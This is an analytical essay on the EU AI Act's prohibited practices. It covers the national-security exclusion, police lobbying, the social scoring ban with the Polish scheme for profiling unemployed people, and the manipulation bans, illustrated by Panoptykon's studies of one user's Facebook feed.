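Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the whole Act, including these rules, even when private companies use them. A security service could therefore give every resident a score based on nationality and debt without breaching Article 5. If it lent the same system to the police to investigate burglaries, the Act would apply to that use.

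The Commission had proposed to exclude only military systems from the Act, and the Council added national security in 2022. Governments argued mainly that the EU had no power to regulate national security, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it the "sole responsibility" of each member state. There is also a practical case for the exclusion, since a security service that has to document its tools for an outside authority may expose its methods.

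The coalition replied in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (AlgorithmWatch, 2024) that EU case law requires a case-by-case assessment and does not support a blanket exemption. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. But the case concerned duties imposed on telecoms companies, and the Court accepted that surveillance a state carries out directly may fall under national law alone. The governments' argument is therefore stronger for a security service that runs its own software than for the companies that supply it. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is ordinary police work and falls under the Act.

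In a Verfassungsblog article for Panoptykon, Konopczyński warned that the officials who called someone a threat to national security would also decide whether the Act applied, and that the person would lose its protection. He thought this especially dangerous in countries with authoritarian tendencies or a weak rule of law, where the targets could be minorities, opposition politicians or activists. For example, in 2021 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found that someone had used Pegasus spyware to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who had run the Polish opposition's 2019 election campaign.

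Szymielewicz had already taken Poland's surveillance laws to the European Court of Human Rights as one of five applicants. In May 2024 the Court ruled that the Polish rules on secret surveillance violated the right to privacy. The case was not about AI, but it supports Konopczyński's doubts about leaving oversight to national governments. It also shows that human rights law still binds security services where the AI Act does not apply, although the applicants waited more than six years for the ruling. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) argue in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that biometric surveillance and algorithmic risk assessments remain largely unregulated when governments use them for national security.

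### How much did the police change?

Police organisations lobbied on the Act both publicly and privately. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention issued a public statement asking for specific exemptions. Jones and Lanneau obtained documents about a less visible body, the European Clearing Board, through which national police forces steer the work of Europol's Innovation Lab. Its Strategic Group on AI, which France and the Netherlands were leading by 2023, met at least 19 times between the Act's proposal and its adoption, and the Act was on the agenda at all but one meeting.

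The group's March 2023 agenda, reproduced in Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure*, highlighted Parliament's draft ban on crime prediction and a proposal to classify emotion recognition as high-risk. According to an internal EU document, the group's contribution "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement. Statewatch could not verify the claim from the documents it had.

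Even if the claim is true, it doesn't explain how the two bans were narrowed. The document dates from February 2023, four months before Parliament adopted the bans, and neither practice is on its list of changes. The evidence against the governments is stronger. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* used internal negotiating documents to show that France and other member states had won more freedom for police and border authorities. Police lobbying may well have influenced those governments, but the group's agendas show only what it discussed.

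### What the campaign got

The coalition published its analysis on 3 April 2024. None of the eleven people credited was from Panoptykon, and the analysis has no list of signatories, so the foundation's part in it is unproven. The coalition called the partial bans "an important signal", but warned in AlgorithmWatch that their loopholes could make the remaining uses look legitimate. There is some risk of that, since a company selling emotion recognition to police will be able to advertise that its product meets EU requirements. According to the Act's preamble, though, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national laws.

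The campaign won a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education, but not in policing or border control, where the people affected are least able to refuse. It also won a ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone. It failed to get a ban on crime predictions about places, and police may still use systems that combine profiling with enough relevant facts. The demand to keep national security within the Act failed completely, as did a demand in the September 2023 appeal to stop EU companies from exporting systems banned in the EU. The 2026 Omnibus did not change either ban or the national-security exclusion.

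## Social scoring and manipulation

The Commission's 2021 proposal already banned social scoring, subliminal manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, so the campaign aimed to widen these bans. Its demands come from the 2021 coalition statement, which Panoptykon helped to draft and Amnesty International published. Szymielewicz had worked on both subjects, first the scoring of unemployed people in Poland and later platforms that profit from data about their users' behaviour.

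| | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 | Coalition's demand, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not use social scoring | Public authorities and those acting for them | Anyone | Add private actors |
| What counts as scoring | Rating people's "trustworthiness" over a certain period | Evaluating or classifying people over a certain period | Remove "trustworthiness" and the time condition |
| Manipulative techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | None |
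| Vulnerabilities | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation | Any sensitive or protected characteristic |
| Effect on behaviour | The system is used "in order to" distort it | Distortion is the objective or the effect | None |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant | Remove the condition |

### Two tests for a social score

Łuczyn described the draft ban as covering systems similar to China's social credit system. The coalition wanted it to cover profiling that already happens in Europe. As an example, Łuczyn cited the Dutch tax administration, which wrongly told thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits between 2013 and 2019. It relied on a system that treated the "wrong" nationality as a reason to investigate. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

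Article 5(1)(c) prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. It also prohibits such scoring if the worse treatment is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did. The 2021 proposal included both tests but applied them only to public authorities.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give examples of prohibited and permitted scoring. A life insurer may not use AI to set people's premiums based on spending data obtained from their bank, because the data comes from an unrelated context. A car insurer may charge a customer more if a device in the car shows that he speeds, since speeding directly affects the risk of an accident, but the increase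 must be proportionate. A town council may not withdraw benefits from residents because an AI system rated them untrustworthy for returning library books late or putting their rubbish out on the wrong day.

The original ban would not have applied to the life insurer or the car insurer, because both are private companies. Ordinary credit scoring stays legal if it uses relevant financial data and follows consumer law. The Act does not define "unrelated", so much will depend on how courts read it. The life insurer could argue that spending on alcohol and cigarettes predicts an early death, and the Commission's contrary view is not binding.

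### How Polish labour offices sorted the unemployed

Panoptykon's report on the profiling of unemployed people was not part of the campaign for the bans, as it was published in October 2015, more than five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Szymielewicz wrote it with Jędrzej Niklas and the sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska. According to Panoptykon's short summary, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), they used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. They found the profiling scheme opaque and discriminatory, and recommended clear rules in law and a right to appeal against the result.

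The scheme ran from 2014 to 2019. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, reconstructed how it worked from internal ministry documents. The software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from data already on file, such as age, gender and education, and staff entered the other sixteen during an interview. Each answer received between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant that the person would be harder to employ. The software totalled the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it, multiplied the totals by set coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries.

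The result put the person in one of three profiles. People in profile I got help finding a job, along with a few other services. People in profile II could get the full range of services, including training and subsidised work, but could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile III had no right to the regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed.

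Staff could overrule the software but changed fewer than 4% of its results. Some, however, adjusted the answers they typed in to get the profile they wanted. The ministry had set the boundaries so that about 20% of people would fall into profile I, 60% into II and 20% into III, and later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Niklas reported in HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) that the actual figures were 2%, 65% and 33%.

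The ministry kept the formula secret, arguing that people would cheat if they knew it. Panoptykon obtained it after an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), Panoptykon launched a campaign in which activists persuaded the Polish Human Rights Commissioner to take the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal found the scheme unconstitutional on the procedural ground that a minister's regulation, rather than a statute, listed the personal data that offices could use. The government withdrew the scheme in 2019.

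### Would Article 5 forbid it now?

The final Act would probably not have covered the Polish scheme in its original form, because the scheme was not AI. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur call it a simple rule-based system and note that other researchers had mistaken it for AI. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their results, and its preamble excludes software that just follows rules written entirely by people. The 2021 proposal might have covered the Polish formula, because its wider definition of AI included logic-based and statistical methods. Business groups objected that this definition would cover software that isn't really AI. For schemes like this one, the narrower definition may matter more than any change to Article 5.

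If the ministry brought the scheme back with the same questions and a model trained on old case files, the new scheme would evaluate people, and those in profile III would be worse off. Having a member of staff sign off the result wouldn't exempt it from the ban, since the Commission's guidelines require only that the score play a sufficiently important role in the decision. The ministry could argue that one interview is not an evaluation "over a certain period of time", the phrase the coalition had wanted to delete. That argument looks weak, because the office's records go back further than the interview, and the Commission's examples of banned systems include one that a labour office uses to score people on the basis of an interview.

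The European Commission compares that example with the Polish scheme in a footnote and cites the 2015 report, naming Szymielewicz as its only author. The office in the example uses marital status, chronic illness and addiction, which the Commission considers to have no apparent connection with the score's purpose. Much of the Polish data, such as education and time out of work, is obviously relevant to finding a job, so the test of unrelated contexts would catch at most parts of the scheme.

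The argument that the treatment was unjustified is stronger. The ministry drew the boundaries to produce groups of a chosen size, so a person could lose access to training without anyone having judged that it would not help. The questionnaire also penalised people for registering to get health insurance, which they had a legal right to do. The government could reply that it was rationing scarce places under a law passed for that purpose, and the Commission is more lenient towards scoring that follows a law specifying the relevant data. The Tribunal's objection would not stop parliament from passing such a law, so whether an AI version was lawful could depend on how the statute was written. An AI version would probably also count as high-risk, because it would control access to public support.

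### From subliminal images to deception

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities. Both bans apply only if the AI system uses a banned technique or exploits a listed vulnerability, this materially distorts someone's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The draft ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques. The European Audiovisual Observatory cites an example from the Commission's guidelines, in which a system flashes images or text during a video too briefly for viewers to notice. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article by academics on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a meta-analysis that found the effect of subliminal stimuli to be small and statistically insignificant. The draft therefore omitted the techniques that work, while the one it banned may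 have little effect. The final Act adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", wording that already appears in *AI Act*, a spring 2023 summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. This was probably the most useful change to either ban, and the coalition had not asked for it in 2021.

The coalition wanted an open list of vulnerabilities that included health, gender, ethnicity, and migration and worker status. Legislators added only "a specific social or economic situation". This wording would cover an AI system that finds people in heavy debt and pushes expensive loans at them, but it would not obviously cover one that targets people because they are ill, unless the illness amounts to a disability.

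The second condition became easier to meet in one respect. The draft required that someone use the system "in order to" distort behaviour, but under the final text the effect is enough. This matters for systems that learn by trial and error what keeps people clicking, because they may distort behaviour without anyone intending it. For manipulation, though, the final text also requires that the system appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

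The coalition wanted to remove the harm condition. It argued that distorting someone's behaviour is itself harmful because it undermines their autonomy. Legislators kept the condition but changed it from "physical or psychological" to "significant" harm, so the ban now covers financial losses but not minor harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites* gives the example of AI-enabled "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments.

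### The business objection

Companies worried that the ban would cover ordinary selling. Łuczyn reported that the trade association Ecommerce Europe wanted the Act to make clear that banning subliminal techniques would not ban AI in marketing or personalisation. A shop that uses AI to offer a discount on shoes a customer looked at yesterday is trying to change what the customer does. Without a harm condition, the shop would risk the heaviest fine in the Act unless a court agreed that this was persuasion and not distortion.

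That is a fair worry, but EU consumer law shows that the coalition's version was workable. Since 2005 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. It uses much the same language about informed decisions and does not require significant harm, yet personalised advertising has flourished under it. The directive also makes the coalition's demand less urgent in sales, because a misleading AI sales tool is already illegal. It leaves a gap for manipulation that has little to do with a purchase, such as a feed that keeps a person scrolling.

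Businesses largely got the reassurance they wanted. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

### Joanna's Facebook feed

Panoptykon studied such a feed twice with Piotr Sapieżyński, a researcher at Northeastern University in Boston. The feed belonged to a young mother whom the foundation called Joanna. One of her parents had died of cancer, and she complained that Facebook kept showing her content about illness.

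Panoptykon's Anna Obem and Karolina Iwańska described the first study, which covered advertising, in EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021). Over two months they analysed more than 2,000 adverts, about one in five of which concerned health. Facebook had assigned Joanna 21 health-related interests, including "oncology" and "genetic disorder". When she switched these off, Facebook inferred new ones, such as "Intensive Care Unit". The number of disturbing adverts rose and fell during the experiment but ended close to where it had started.

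The second study, in June and July 2023, covered posts that Facebook labelled "suggested for you". Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) ("Worried about your health?") counted more than 2,500 of them in just under two months. Of these, 1,416, or about 27 a day, were on subjects Joanna had identified as distressing, such as sudden deaths and the symptoms of fatal diseases. For a week she clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness, then waited, but she noticed no improvement. Sapieżyński said this was because her history still resembled that of people who engaged with such posts, and the algorithm treats engagement as a sign that a person wants more.

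These studies cover one person, who had already complained, and Panoptykon reported no comparison with other users. Alarming health stories are common clickbait, so the studies can't show how much of the content reached Joanna because of her anxiety and how much reaches everybody. They are better evidence that the controls failed, because they compare Joanna's own feed before and after she used them.

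Facebook's recommendation system might well count as AI, but Article 5's ban on manipulation fits Joanna's case poorly because the posts were in plain view. She could argue that a button that doesn't work is deceptive, but she would also have to show which decision it led her to make. The article's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities looks more promising. Panoptykon described her as struggling with a health-related anxiety disorder, which could count as a disability if it is long-term and serious enough. The ban can apply even if the system wasn't designed to exploit her disorder, as long as it distorted her behaviour.

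The researchers counted posts but did not measure whether the posts led Joanna to spend longer on Facebook or do anything else differently, or what happened to her anxiety. A therapist whom Panoptykon quoted cited research linking five hours a day on social media to a higher risk of anxiety disorders, but that is weak evidence of what these posts did to Joanna. A regulator with access to Facebook's internal data might be able to prove distortion and significant harm, but a single user almost certainly couldn't.

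### Why Szymielewicz turned to the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, avoids much of this problem of proof. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to health and fundamental rights, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check the assessments and the Commission reviews them. Nobody has to prove that a particular post harmed a particular person, and the company holding the data must do the first analysis.

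In 2023, Szymielewicz told the European AI Fund that if platforms did the assessments properly, people would finally learn which harms come from a platform's design and which from "natural patterns in human behaviour". She said that Panoptykon was examining recommendation algorithms for "manipulative and addictive features", and she wanted the Commission to set up a formal way for civil-society groups to advise it. She acknowledged that the weakness of the DSA approach is its dependence on enforcement against very large companies, two of which, Amazon and Zalando, were already challenging the Commission in court.

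Commenting on the second Facebook study, she noted that the DSA obliges large platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling. It does not require a button like the one Joanna used, but Szymielewicz argued that if a platform offers such a control, it should work. Panoptykon also quoted her as wanting the Commission to look closely at the harm that recommendation systems do. In 2021, while the DSA was still being negotiated, her colleagues had gone further and asked that users be able to replace a platform's recommendation system with another provider's. The final DSA does not require this.

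Parliament tried to bring these systems under the AI Act as well. Its June 2023 text classed the AI that very large social media platforms use to recommend users' posts as high-risk. Facebook would then have had to meet the duties for high-risk systems as well as those under the DSA. Negotiators dropped the addition in the trilogue. There was a reasonable case for this, since the two laws would have overlapped, but it leaves Article 5, whose conditions are hard to meet, as the AI Act's main limit on what a feed may do to its users.

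### What survived

The coalition got the social scoring ban extended to private companies and the word "trustworthiness" removed. It won a small part of the longer list of vulnerabilities it wanted, and lost on the time condition and the harm condition. It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to these results. The Council's position of December 2022 already applied the scoring ban to private companies and added people's social or economic situation to the list of vulnerabilities, so governments accepted these demands before Parliament had voted, although they resisted the campaign on policing.

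Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum later reviewed the social scoring ban, it found that no authority had announced any action under it.
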